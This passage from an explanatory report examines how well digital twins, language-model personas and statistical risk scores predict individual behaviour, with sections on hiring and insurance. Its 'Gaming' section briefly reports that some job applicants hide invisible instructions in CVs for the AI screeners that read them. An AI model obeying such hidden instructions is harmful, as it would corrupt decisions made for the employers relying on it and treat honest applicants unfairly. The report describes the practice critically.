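However, the two figures come from different models. Google's Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, with a correlation of 0.50. Alibaba's Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, with an accuracy of 76.7%. Given only 38 basic demographic facts, Gemma reached an accuracy of 74.8% and a correlation of 0.36, and Qwen reached 71.7% and 0.30. The additional answers raised accuracy by only four or five percentage points, but almost doubled Qwen's correlation.

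The researchers think the German panel contains more information about what makes each person different. The choice of test questions probably helped too. The researchers drew the held-out questions at random from the same survey. Most concerned matters such as migration, housing, work and income, and fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. Someone's job and household reveal a lot about their income, but no similar facts reveal as much about how they would react to an unfamiliar news article. The panel also includes many recent refugees and migrants as well as long-term residents, and the large differences between these groups are easier to detect.

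More answers helped here, unlike longer interviews in Li and colleagues' study. The average correlation was about 0.22 higher for the full twins than for the demographic personas, although the last quarter of the answers contributed little. Answers chosen at random worked as well as answers chosen because people differed widely on them. Extra survey answers probably helped because they covered new subjects, so one of them was more likely to be relevant, whereas a longer interview stayed on the same subject.

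Another way to improve the ranking of individuals is calibration, which means using statistics to correct the twins' answers. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, tested this on film ratings from 500 people. Suppose nobody has yet rated a new film. The method has three steps:

1. Ask everyone's twin to rate the new film and 249 other films.
2. Use the twins' ratings to learn a rule for predicting the new film's rating from the other 249.
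3. Apply that rule to the real people's ratings of the other films.

The method can work even if the twins' predictions of what each person likes are wrong, as long as they are roughly right about which films appeal to the same people. Its best version raised the average correlation across people from 0.35 to 0.52. Putting each person's other ratings into the twin's prompt instead raised it only to 0.41, so the method's gain did not come just from having more data.

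Fan and colleagues also tried the method on 13 versions of the Columbia twins and reported that the best techniques improved correlations by 11% to 417%. The 417% figure partly reflects a low starting point. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so one that more than quintuples must have started below 0.2.

Simpler corrections improve predictions about individuals less. Zhang and Ma used a sample of real answers to correct the twins' average on each personality question. As expected, this had little effect on the correlation across people, because adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that human data can correct a twin's average error but cannot supply information about individuals that the predictions lack. In the film study, that information came from people's real ratings of other films.

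The calibrated system is therefore partly a risk score. It applies a statistical rule to facts about a real person, but it learned the rule from simulated people instead of past cases. An employer using it would still need each applicant's honest answers to a set of related questions.

### Sounding like someone

A model can imitate a person's writing without being able to predict that person's choices. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested imitation with a version of the Turing test called the Personal Imitation Game. One player chats by text with a friend and an impostor for up to ten minutes and has to decide which is the friend.

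The researchers first ran the game with groups of three people who knew each other well. The players identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not reliably better than guessing. Fooling someone's friends in a short text chat is therefore not very hard, even for a human.

They then built an AI impostor of the study's lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with an archive of about 434,000 messages from a decade of his conversations, his personality test results, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each new message, the software searched the archive for relevant passages and added them to the prompt.

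Twenty of his friends and colleagues took part without knowing that one player was an AI. When the AI competed against a human friend who was also pretending to be him, players picked the AI as the real person in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the man himself, they picked him in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so the study does not show whether the AI was more convincing than his friends or less convincing than he was. When asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected that a player might be an AI.

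The AI picked up his style but overdid it. Players noticed that it used too many emojis and repeated the same greeting three times. Some also noticed that it behaved differently from him. It didn't react when one player called it incompetent, and the player said the real man would have pushed back. Another thought he would have taken more initiative. The model's instructions to keep to the topic may partly explain these differences.

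The game did not measure whether the AI could predict his decisions. The players discussed imaginary emergencies, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and nobody checked the AI's proposals against his own. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which fine-tuning on a volunteer's messages captured everyday chat style better, while systems that looked up relevant material did better on personal opinions and preferences.

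Twins made from questionnaires have roughly the opposite strengths to the chat impostor. Zhang and Ma had the twins write about their memories of the pandemic and compared the results with what the real people had written. Adding detailed survey answers to the demographic facts brought the themes of the twins' texts, such as threat and nostalgia, closer to those of the human accounts, but did not make the writing itself more human. The twins mentioned fewer specific names, places and dates than people did, used a wider vocabulary, and varied much less in how long their texts were.

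## From survey answers to real conduct

Employers, insurers and police forces want to know what a person will do, often years from now. The Stanford and Columbia groups mainly tested their digital twins against survey answers. When Stanford's twins were used to predict choices about small sums of money, their predictions barely distinguished one participant from another. Most evidence about real conduct comes from statistical models that resemble risk scores. Digital twins don't use records of past outcomes, so outperforming those models would probably be difficult.

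### The Fragile Families Challenge

In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams competed to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). The outcomes included school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship in the past year (*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025).

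The teams used a survey that had followed more than 4,000 families since the child's birth. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and carers and tested the children, which produced 12,942 pieces of information about each child up to age 9. The teams also received the age-15 outcomes of 2,121 children to train their models. The organisers withheld other children's outcomes to test the models.

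They scored the predictions by explained variance, or R². A score of 0 means a model did no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 means every prediction was perfect. The best score for grades was 0.19, which corresponds to a correlation across people of about 0.44 between predicted and actual grades. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) puts the best scores for several of the outcomes at around 0.2. The winning models were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables that an expert had picked.

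To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

X is the model's data about a person, f(X) is its prediction and Y is the real outcome. The first term on the right is the variation among people whose data are identical. Suppose two girls gave the same answers to every question, but one later has a grade average of 2.0 and the other 4.0. Any model must make the same prediction for both, and the best one, 3.0, is wrong by a point each time. The second term is the model's error in estimating that average of 3.0. Better algorithms and larger samples can reduce only the second term.

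The interviews revealed several reasons why children with similar data had different grades. A girl called Bella eventually dropped out of school after her father died and her mother became depressed. Her father's death came after the last round of data the models could use. A boy called Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because he attended online school from the basement that term and played video games there. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

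Other causes already existed at the time of the survey, but the survey missed them. An elderly neighbour got one girl, Lola, ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Another girl, Hennessey, said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

A long open-ended interview, like those used to build the Stanford twins, might well have recorded the neighbour and the fights, but not a death that hadn't happened yet. Even knowing about the neighbour might not have improved the predictions much, since the researchers found no short list of missing questions that would have helped with most children.

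### Hundreds of outcomes

Other outcomes might have been easier to predict than these six. In *Machine Learning Models … Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average.

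The most predictable outcomes were mostly physical or slow to change, such as height (0.62), the parents' marital status (0.63) and household income (0.53). Sophisticated modelling added little even to these predictions. A child's sex and height at age 9 predicted height at 15 as well as the winning model did. For the typical outcome, the winning model improved on a single-variable regression by just 0.01.

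Outcomes for the parents alone were easier to predict than outcomes for the teenager alone (a median R² of 0.11 against 0.02), so screening adults may work somewhat better than these studies of teenagers suggest. Predictions over a few months may also be easier than predictions over six years. But the test favoured the models, because Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested them on children of the same age in the same years. An employer or insurer has to rely on patterns from past years, which may no longer hold.

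### Models of whole lives

Some researchers blame these results on methods that ignore the order of events in a person's life. The Danish model life2vec was an early attempt to use that order. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but its developers trained it on records of life events instead of text. According to *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), the records covered six million Danes, and the order of events carried information about who would die.

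Few countries have records like Denmark's, so Liu and colleagues started from a language model that already contained general knowledge about jobs, families and illness. They fine-tuned it on written life histories of about 65,000 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel. To test it, they cut a history off at a random point and had the model predict the next event and the person's age when it happened. The model got both right in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional model.

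Most of the model's advantage came from predicting when events would happen. On the type of event alone, it scored 61.6% against 58.2%. Some events also follow others almost automatically, as leaving military service follows entering it. When the next event was the person's death, the model predicted it 29.8% of the time, about three times as often as the best alternative. An insurer would also need to know how often it predicted deaths that didn't occur.

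A Dutch competition let researchers compare how well several of these methods predicted which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers worked with a detailed survey, and some also used government records on the whole Dutch population of that age.

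The organisers used a measure called F1, which combines two shares: among people who had a child, the share the model identified, and among people the model identified, the share who had a child. F1 is low if either share is low.

| | Government records (about 6 million people) | Survey (1,382 people with known outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 using only people's stated intentions | not available | 0.64 |
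| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Share of new parents the best model found | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child | 55% | 91% |

Conventional models based on decision trees did best in both columns. A fine-tuned version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model each reached 0.57 on the government records, slightly below the winning model's 0.59. The demographic model looks worse than it should because several teams adjusted their cut-off to maximise F1, while the organisers left the simple models' cut-off at 50%. Even so, detailed personal data clearly helped here.

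Accuracy on the government records, however, hardly improved once a model had about 100,000 people to learn from. Predictions from the survey were better largely because people had been asked whether they intended to have a child. That answer alone gave an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models beat that score. People lose nothing by telling a researcher their plans honestly, but a job applicant has a reason to lie if the employer would rather avoid paying for parental leave.

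Part of the remaining error was due to chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated how long couples take to conceive and how often pregnancies and contraception fail. They found that even a model with perfect knowledge of people's ages, partners and intentions would have reached an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey. The real models scored well below that, so the data or the methods also missed some of what was predictable about these people.

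Peng and colleagues also tried building their digital twins on Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Such a model might be a better starting point than an ordinary chatbot, since it has learned from what people chose and not only from what they wrote. In this side experiment, though, its performance was "overall not satisfactory". Peng and colleagues suggest that the underlying Llama model may be too weak, or that their questions differed too much from Centaur's training material. Whether a twin built on a stronger model of this kind would do better remains untested in their study.

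### Accurate for groups

Predictions of real conduct can be very accurate for groups. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) studied how much job-training programmes in the United States raise participants' earnings. Their "twins" are statistical predictions made without a language model. They trained a machine-learning model on the tax records of people who had not taken part, to predict earnings from characteristics such as age, work history and neighbourhood. They then used it to predict what each participant would have earned without the training. The estimated effect of the programme is the participants' actual average earnings minus this predicted average.

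The researchers checked their estimates against 37 randomised trials, which had assigned places by chance. In the trial of Year Up United, a programme for disadvantaged young adults, training raised earnings by $9,627 a year. The estimate from tax records was $10,116. Across all 37 trials, the correlation between the two kinds of estimate was 0.93, and their typical errors were about the same ($2,073 for the tax-record estimates and $2,126 for the trials). Chetty has an interest in the method because he leads an organisation that uses it to invest in training programmes.

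The correlation of 0.93 is based on one average from each trial, and would be astonishingly high for predictions about individuals. Suppose the model's estimate for a single person is typically wrong by $20,000, and is as likely to be too high as too low. In a group of 500 people, most of these errors cancel out, so the estimated average would typically be off by only about $900 ($20,000 divided by the square root of 500). The model could therefore give an excellent estimate for the programme even if it were nearly useless to a lender assessing one borrower.

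One kind of error in the study matters much more for individuals. In some programmes for adults, participants' earnings fell sharply in the year they enrolled, and the model failed to predict much of the fall. Many of these people had probably enrolled because they had just lost a job, which could not be seen in their earlier records. The group's earnings later returned to the predicted path, so Chetty and colleagues still got the long-term effect right. But a landlord who had relied on the prediction for one of those people that year might have received the rent very late.

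### What a weak prediction is worth

A prediction doesn't have to be accurate about individuals to be profitable. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 1,000 jobs, and the employer hires the tenth with the highest predicted performance. If predicted and true performance both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the correlation between them determines how good the hires will be:

| Correlation between prediction and performance | Hires who truly belong in the top tenth | Hires who are below the average applicant | Average advantage of hires, in standard deviations |
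|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (choosing at random) | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 36% | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 16% | 0.88 |

The Columbia twins had an average correlation of 0.20 with survey answers, and their correlation with job performance could easily be lower. The best prediction of grades in the Fragile Families Challenge had a correlation of about 0.44, close to the value in the table's bottom row.

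The last column is the correlation multiplied by 1.755, which is how far the top tenth of a normal distribution lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations. If one standard deviation of performance is worth $20,000 a year to the employer, even a correlation of 0.2 means that each hire brings in about $7,000 a year more than someone chosen at random, or $7 million a year for all 1,000. At $50 per applicant, the screening costs $500,000. A real employer would gain less, because without the screening it would read CVs and hold interviews rather than choose at random.

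The same screening treats individual applicants badly. Of the 1,000 people who would have done the job best, the employer rejects about 830. It hires about 360 people who are worse than the average applicant. In a random pair of one hired and one rejected applicant, the rejected one would be better at the job about 39% of the time. On average, rejected applicants are only 0.04 standard deviations below the average applicant, so a rejection is very weak evidence that someone would have done badly. The employer still profits, so it has little reason to find out which rejections were mistakes.

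### Checking a tool that is already in use

An employer will probably judge its screening tool by how its hires turn out, but it never observes how the rejected applicants would have done. Suppose it uses the tool to hire 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 800 of those hires do well. If 8,000 of the 10,000 applicants would have done well, hiring at random would have produced about the same result.

Missing outcomes can also make a good tool look bad. If a tool's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and the employer hires strictly by score, the correlation among the hires will be only about 0.23. The hires all have high scores, so the differences between their scores are small compared with their differences in everything the tool doesn't measure.

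The Dutch birth study shows how different the missing people can be, although in that case they had dropped out of a survey. The researchers initially knew the outcomes of 987 people in the training data, roughly 22% of whom had had a child. They then found outcomes for another 701 people in government records, and the share for the combined group fell to 15%, so only around 5% of the added people had had a child. Anyone who assumed that the missing people were like the others would have overestimated their births several times over.

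Government records can sometimes fill such gaps, but they cannot show how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job. To find out, the employer has to hire some people regardless of their scores. It could score all 10,000 applicants, hide the scores from managers and fill 200 of the jobs by lottery. The correlation between score and performance among those 200 would be an estimate for all applicants. If the true correlation were 0.2, the margin of error would be about 0.13 either way, just small enough to distinguish the tool from a useless one. Testing predictions of something rare, such as theft, would take a much larger lottery, and few organisations would be willing to run a lottery to test predictions of serious danger.

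A second problem is that acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If Year Up United gave its places to the applicants with the highest predicted earnings, and the predictions were random, the training would still lead those applicants to earn nearly $10,000 a year more than those with low scores. The predictions would then appear accurate. If the programme instead chose the applicants with the lowest predicted earnings, the training would raise their pay and make even accurate predictions look wrong.

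Allocating the places by lottery solves this too, as long as the staff don't know the scores. These are invented average earnings from such a trial:

| | Got a place | Got no place |
|---|---|---|
| High score | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Low score | $29,000 | $19,000 |

People with high scores earn $2,000 more than people with low scores, whether or not they had the training. The training itself adds $10,000. If the programme had admitted only people with high scores, its staff would have seen only the $31,000 that high scorers earn with training and the $19,000 that low scorers earn without it. They might have concluded that the score predicts a difference of $12,000.

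This trial measures how well the score predicts, but not whether the organisation makes better decisions by using it. To learn that, an employer could use the tool for a random half of its vacancies and its old procedure for the rest, then compare how the hires in each half perform. To learn how the tool affects applicants, it would also have to follow up the people it rejected in both halves. It would need to repeat the trial from time to time, because applicants adapt. For example, someone who learns that employers build simulations from social media posts can start posting what they think employers want to see.

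## Use in hiring

Several companies offer or are developing what they call digital twins of job candidates. The products have little in common. Some are chatbots that applicants make to represent themselves, and others are ordinary scored tests with a new name. There appears to be no published study linking the output of such a twin to how well the person later did the job.

### What vendors sell

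Ashutosh Garg, chief executive of the hiring-software company Eightfold AI, launched a platform called TwinCafe in 2026. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) reports that job seekers upload a CV, a LinkedIn profile and work samples, and get a link to an AI twin that recruiters can question about past jobs or gaps in employment. Garg expects recruiters to eventually send AI agents to question the twins, so that an employer could interview every applicant instead of five.

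Garg also hopes that twins will take over the fact-checking that fills much of a first interview. This seems unlikely to work, because the twin's only source is what the candidate uploaded. If the candidate inflated a job title on the CV, the twin will repeat it. The twin can explain a career break only if the candidate supplied the explanation or the model makes one up.

Smaller companies have similar ideas. Notchup offers job seekers a clone that deals with employers "24/7", according to Sailor, who presented it on the site Product Hunt. At the tiny start-up Obaet, digital twins "evaluate each other" before any people meet.

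Deeper Signals' *Ekho* is the product closest to a simulation of a candidate. It represents each employee with a language-model agent based on personality and values tests, expertise and career history. An employer choosing an executive can add an agent for a finalist and simulate the leadership team's next six months, up to thousands of times. Deeper Signals is still looking for organisations to help develop it.

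*A Memo on the Scientific Foundations of a Behavioral Digital Twin* (2026) sets out Deeper Signals' reasoning for its tool: personality tests predict job performance to some extent, language models can simulate organisations, and a model given a personality profile tends to behave accordingly. The company calls the combination a "product hypothesis". It presents no data linking its simulations to anyone's performance, and validation is still on its research agenda. It expects the tool to be better at spotting risks, such as a clash between a new executive and the existing team, than at recommending strategy.

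Some of the evidence it cites is weaker than it looks. For example, the Stanford twins' score of 66% of participants' own consistency in economic games comes from an earlier version of that study. In the latest version, the interview twins were no more accurate in those games than predicting the average choice for everyone. Repeating a simulation a thousand times shows how much the results vary, but it doesn't fix this kind of error. If the model is wrong about how the finance chief takes criticism, it will probably be wrong in most of the runs.

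Other "twins" don't simulate the candidate. Zaytsev, in *Twins To Go*, describes an "AI talent twin" as a model of how someone learns, adapts and makes decisions, rather than a replica of them. His company, Dandelion Civilization, has candidates spend 20 to 40 minutes on simulated work problems and gives the employer a report, according to BriefGlance's *Beyond the Resume* (2026). This is a scored test, since the candidates do the exercise themselves. The company advertises "scientifically validated simulations" in a vendor directory, SHRM's *Workforce Analytics*, but keeps its models proprietary. MokaHR's *Why Your AI ATS Already Builds One* applies the term even more loosely, to the records that any modern applicant-tracking system keeps. Michaelides (2026), in *Do You Need A Digital Twin To Get Hired?*, concludes that most current products are closer to enhanced profiles, with limited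 predictive value.

Most AI tools used in hiring assess what real applicants submit or say, rather than simulating the applicants. Résumé rankers score the documents applicants submit, and applicants have sued two makers of screening software, Workday and Eightfold. AI interviewers question the applicants themselves, and Eightfold also sells one (Eightfold AI, 2025).

Employees also use twins for their own work. Mortgage Professional America's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?* reports that the consultancy Bloor Research offers one to every new employee, and that its chief analyst's twin answers colleagues' questions around the clock. An employer could reuse such a twin to test how someone might perform under pressure before promoting them. Kaelyn Lowmaster of the research firm Gartner had not yet seen this happen. Anjali Malik, an employment lawyer, warned that it would give "an illusion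 of precision".

### How well existing methods work

Psychologists have measured how well hiring methods predict job performance for about a century. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues compare their own 2022 estimates with the best-known ones, which Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers the same way. In a work sample test, candidates do part of the job.

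| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate | Validity in the weakest tenth of settings is below | White–Black gap in scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
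| Questionnaire on conscientiousness at work | none | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| Questionnaire on conscientiousness in general | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.49 |

Methods tied to a particular job tend to have higher validity than measures of general traits. Validity also varies a lot between settings. For structured interviews it averages 0.42, but ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings.

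Before reporting these correlations, researchers correct them for unreliable measures of performance. If two managers would rate the same employee differently, even a perfect test couldn't match both ratings. The correction divides the raw correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. For assessment centres, where candidates for management jobs go through a set of exercises, Sackett and colleagues first assumed a reliability of 0.60 and estimated a validity of 0.29. With a reliability of 0.46, based on new evidence, the estimate rose to 0.33 (0.29 × √(0.60/0.46)).

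The second correction, for range restriction, is the disputed one. It makes up for the narrower spread of scores among employees, which lowers the correlation. If *r* is the correlation among employees and *U* is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the employees', the usual correction is:

corrected *r* = *Ur* / √(1 + (*U*² − 1)*r*²)

If the correlation among employees is 0.25, the corrected figure is 0.35 when their scores are 70% as spread out as the applicants', and 0.28 when they are 90% as spread out.

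Earlier researchers took large corrections for range restriction from studies that tested applicants and followed up those hired, then applied them to all studies. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already worked for the employer and had usually been hired on some basis other than the test. Sackett and colleagues argue that range restriction is generally small in those studies, and that without good information it is safer not to correct for it.

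Oh, Le and Roth object that range restriction can also be substantial in studies that test current employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, for instance if the employer hired only applicants who scored in the top tenth on a measure very similar to the new test, but they consider it rare. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they also say they favour correcting for it when the necessary information exists.

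The dispute matters most for cognitive tests, which fell from near the top of the list to the middle. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts their validity even lower, at 0.22, using only data from this century. If the critics are right, existing methods are better than the table suggests, and a twin would have to predict more accurately to improve on them.

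### What a twin would have to add

A twin could be useful without being better than a structured interview, provided it told the employer something the interview didn't. Suppose the interview has a validity of 0.42 and the twin's prediction has a validity of 0.20. The best combination of the two has a validity *R* given by:

*R*² = (0.42² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.42 × 0.20 × *c*) / (1 − *c*²)

Here *c* is the correlation between the twin's predictions and the interview scores. The combined validity is 0.47 when *c* is 0, which is a worthwhile gain, and 0.43 when *c* is 0.3. When *c* is about 0.48, the twin adds nothing. The predictions and scores would probably be correlated, since a CV and an interview cover much the same history.

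An employer that already combines several methods has less to gain from adding another. Sackett and colleagues calculate that six common methods together have a validity of 0.61, and that leaving out the cognitive test lowers this only to 0.56.

A twin also has to predict better than the data it is built from. If that data comes from a personality questionnaire, a simple formula can easily turn the answers into a score. Deeper Signals proposes that the simulation adds something by showing how the candidate's personality plays out among particular colleagues. Comparing the simulation's predictions with the plain questionnaire scores for the same people would test this.

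Detecting a small gain requires a large study. An employer would need performance data on about 160 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting the twin's contribution if the twin's predictions were unrelated to the interview scores, and about 1,100 if *c* were 0.3. The vendor would also have to choose the question to ask the twin in advance, because a twin can answer any number of questions and some of the answers will match job performance by luck.

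### Personality from faces, videos and profiles

Several tools try to infer an applicant's personality without asking about it. The video-interview company HireVue used to promote its video-based assessments as giving "excellent insight" into attributes including personality, according to the slides *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025).

Guenzel and colleagues also used an existing algorithm to estimate the Big Five traits of 96,000 MBA graduates from their LinkedIn photos. The estimates predicted the rank of a graduate's business school, pay, job moves and career advancement. They were about as predictive as race, attractiveness or educational background, and were only weakly related to test scores. This method is a statistical model and does not simulate anyone.

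Race and attractiveness predict careers partly because employers and colleagues treat people differently according to how they look, and a photo could predict pay for the same reason. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* reports that the study considers several explanations. Genes and hormones may influence both face and personality, but the way others see a person, and the way a person poses, may also matter. An employer that screened by photo could therefore be copying other employers' prejudices, and the tool would still look accurate when checked against salaries.

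Critics also dispute the algorithm itself, listing the 2020 paper behind it among about two dozen "ML-laundered" works, according to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*.

Even a sound method of inferring personality would have limited value for hiring. A general conscientiousness questionnaire has a validity of 0.21 for predicting job performance. If a model's estimate from a photo or a set of posts correlated at 0.4 with the questionnaire score, and carried no other information about job performance, its validity would be about 0.08 (0.4 × 0.21). Text may be no more accurate than photos for the applicants who matter most. In a test by Di Cursi and colleagues, GPT-4's estimates of openness from Facebook posts were least accurate for the least open quarter of people.

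Employers can nonetheless buy such profiles. The recruitment platform Manatal collects public social media data about applicants, which it calls "candidate enrichment". Brookings' *Digital footprints and job matching* speculates that hiring algorithms could later use search histories, fitness apps and choice of phone, and might estimate the lowest salary someone would accept. The article offers no evidence that these data would predict performance, but points out that people with little online presence could be excluded.

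### Tests of language-model screening

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested language models on a simpler task, choosing the better-qualified candidate from pairs of AI-written CVs. Most models chose correctly over 95% of the time when the difference in qualifications was largest, but many did so less than 90% of the time when it was smallest, and small differences are probably common among real applicants. GPT-4o-mini was up to 16% less accurate on CVs written by Claude than on those written by Gemini. The study calls its measure "criterion validity", but the candidates were invented, so it could test only whether models picked the better CV, not whether the people they picked would perform better at work.

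For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. It created ten identical job listings for a technologist and applied to each with the same CV under a different name (Technologist Test Candidate 1, 2 and so on), then did the same for a legal officer. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to determine whether a candidate got an interview or a rejection.

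The group also had ChatGPT write a CV from the wording of the job description. Both platforms tended to score these CVs higher than the human-written ones, although the AI versions named no employers or universities. This biases the scores against applicants who write their own CVs and rewards people for leaving out information an employer could check.

The inconsistency also makes discrimination harder to detect. The standard test for racial or sex bias is to submit the same CV under names associated with different groups. If a platform gives identical CVs different scores, one such pair cannot establish bias, so an auditor has to score each version many times and compare the averages. Privacy International's two comparisons did not vary race or sex, but future tests should, because older hiring software has been biased. Amazon abandoned an automated recruitment system because it favoured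 men, who made up most of the company's past successful hires.

### From averages to stereotypes

A twin can discriminate even if it contains no rule about race, sex or age. Suppose a model is estimating how well two applicants, aged 30 and 58, will adapt to new software. The individual evidence for each is worth 80 out of 100, but the model predicts averages of 70 for people aged 30 and 60 for people aged 58. If it gives the individual evidence a weight of 30% and the age-group average 70%, the younger applicant scores 73 and the older one 66, so an employer with a pass mark of 70 rejects the older one. If the weights were 80% and 20%, they would score 78 and 76, and both would pass.

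No language model applies this formula explicitly, but the Columbia twins behaved somewhat as if they did, because their answers were closer to those of demographic personas than to those of the real people. Deleting the applicant's age might not help much, because the model can infer it from the year of a degree or a first job.

The group averages may be wrong, since the model learned them from text that includes people's prejudices. But even correct averages lead to unequal treatment of equally good applicants. Relying on them can reduce a forecaster's average error, so a vendor that only tried to maximise accuracy might make the unequal treatment worse.

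Simulated people can also be too consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares language-model respondents with 263 real employees on scales of attitudes to change, engagement and job performance. The models could reproduce the direction of the relationships between these qualities, but their respondents varied too little and were too coherent. A real employee may complain about every reorganisation and still be the most productive person in the office, but a simulation of that person could easily predict poor work from the complaints.

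### Gaming

Applicants already adapt to automated screening. Dynamic Business' *Boomerang hires, fake candidates and AI interviewers* reports that some CVs contain invisible instructions for the AI that reads them. In a survey cited by SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills*, 59% of hiring managers suspected candidates of using AI during live assessments.

A candidate who controls the twin can choose its documents, question it before any recruiter does, and rewrite the material until the answers sound right. A twin built by the employer is harder to manipulate, but only slightly if it relies on a CV, a questionnaire and public posts. An applicant could give the same material to a commercial language model, ask it the employer's likely questions, and edit the material to improve the answers.

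This also limits what employers can conclude from tests on existing staff. Those employees have little reason to embellish their answers, so a twin might predict their performance well but fail with applicants competing for a job.

### The case for trying it

The usual hiring methods are often poor. Unstructured interviews have an average validity of only 0.19, and no validity in about a tenth of settings. They also show a larger gap between Black and White applicants than structured interviews do. Structured interviews are much better, but they take too long to give to thousands of applicants, so employers reject many people after barely reading their CVs. A cheap tool that predicted performance even modestly well could give some of them a chance. Zaytsev expects people without conventional experience to benefit most.

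Software is also easier to audit than a manager. An auditor can submit thousands of CVs that differ only in the name, whereas an interviewer would soon notice that they were otherwise identical. A vendor can make the software's scores more consistent by scoring each applicant 20 times and taking the average.

These are good arguments for automated assessment, but most of them don't require a twin. An employer that wants to interview everyone can have an AI interviewer put the same questions to the real applicants, who can describe things that aren't in their CVs. The model might still score the answers badly, but it wouldn't have to guess them. A twin does save applicants time, which matters to someone applying for 200 jobs. Its other advantage would be predicting reactions to situations that an interview can't reproduce, such as six months with a difficult chief executive, but there is least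 evidence for these predictions.

Even for AI assessments of real candidates, agreement with an older test is weak evidence of accuracy. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI can improve hiring* describes more than 550 candidates at the company Athena who took both AI-scored work simulations and conventional tests. Of these, 83.4% failed both. But if two unrelated tests each rejected 90% of candidates, 81% would fail both by chance. The article suggests hiring people who pass either test and tracking their performance. This would show which method was right when they disagreed, but not how many good candidates both had rejected.

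A cheap first study would build twins of several hundred current employees and compare the predictions with performance ratings by managers who hadn't seen them. The vendor could stop if the twins failed this test. Otherwise, the next trial would need real applicants, some of them hired by lottery regardless of their scores. Each applicant would have a twin, an AI interview, a structured human interview and a score from a simple formula using the twin's inputs. The researchers would coach a random half of the applicants on how to impress the twin and compare the errors for different groups. An employer would have a reason to use twins if they predicted performance better than the formula and the interviews, kept that advantage among the coached applicants, and didn't wrongly reject more people from one group than another.

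## Use in insurance

Insurers use risk scores to predict which customers will make a claim. They can test these predictions better than employers can test theirs, because they know which customers made one. No insurer appears to have documented using digital twins of individual policyholders.

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) explains how an American car insurer sets a price. The insurer starts from a base rate for the state and multiplies it by factors for the driver, car, location and level of cover. Another factor depends on past accidents, traffic violations and credit records, such as missed payments or a bankruptcy. The insurer then adds an amount for overheads and profit.

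Many insurers also offer telematics programmes, which track people's driving through the car itself, a plug-in device or a phone app. Drivers who seem safe can save as much as 30% or 40%, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, while those who seem risky may save nothing.

Insurers also use software to look for fraud. Financier Worldwide's *Smarter processing* reports that the travel insurer PassportCard builds a profile of each customer and flags unusual behaviour for staff to review. Insurers can also set prices by estimating how large a price rise each customer would accept without leaving, which is called price optimisation.

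### How well driving data predict claims

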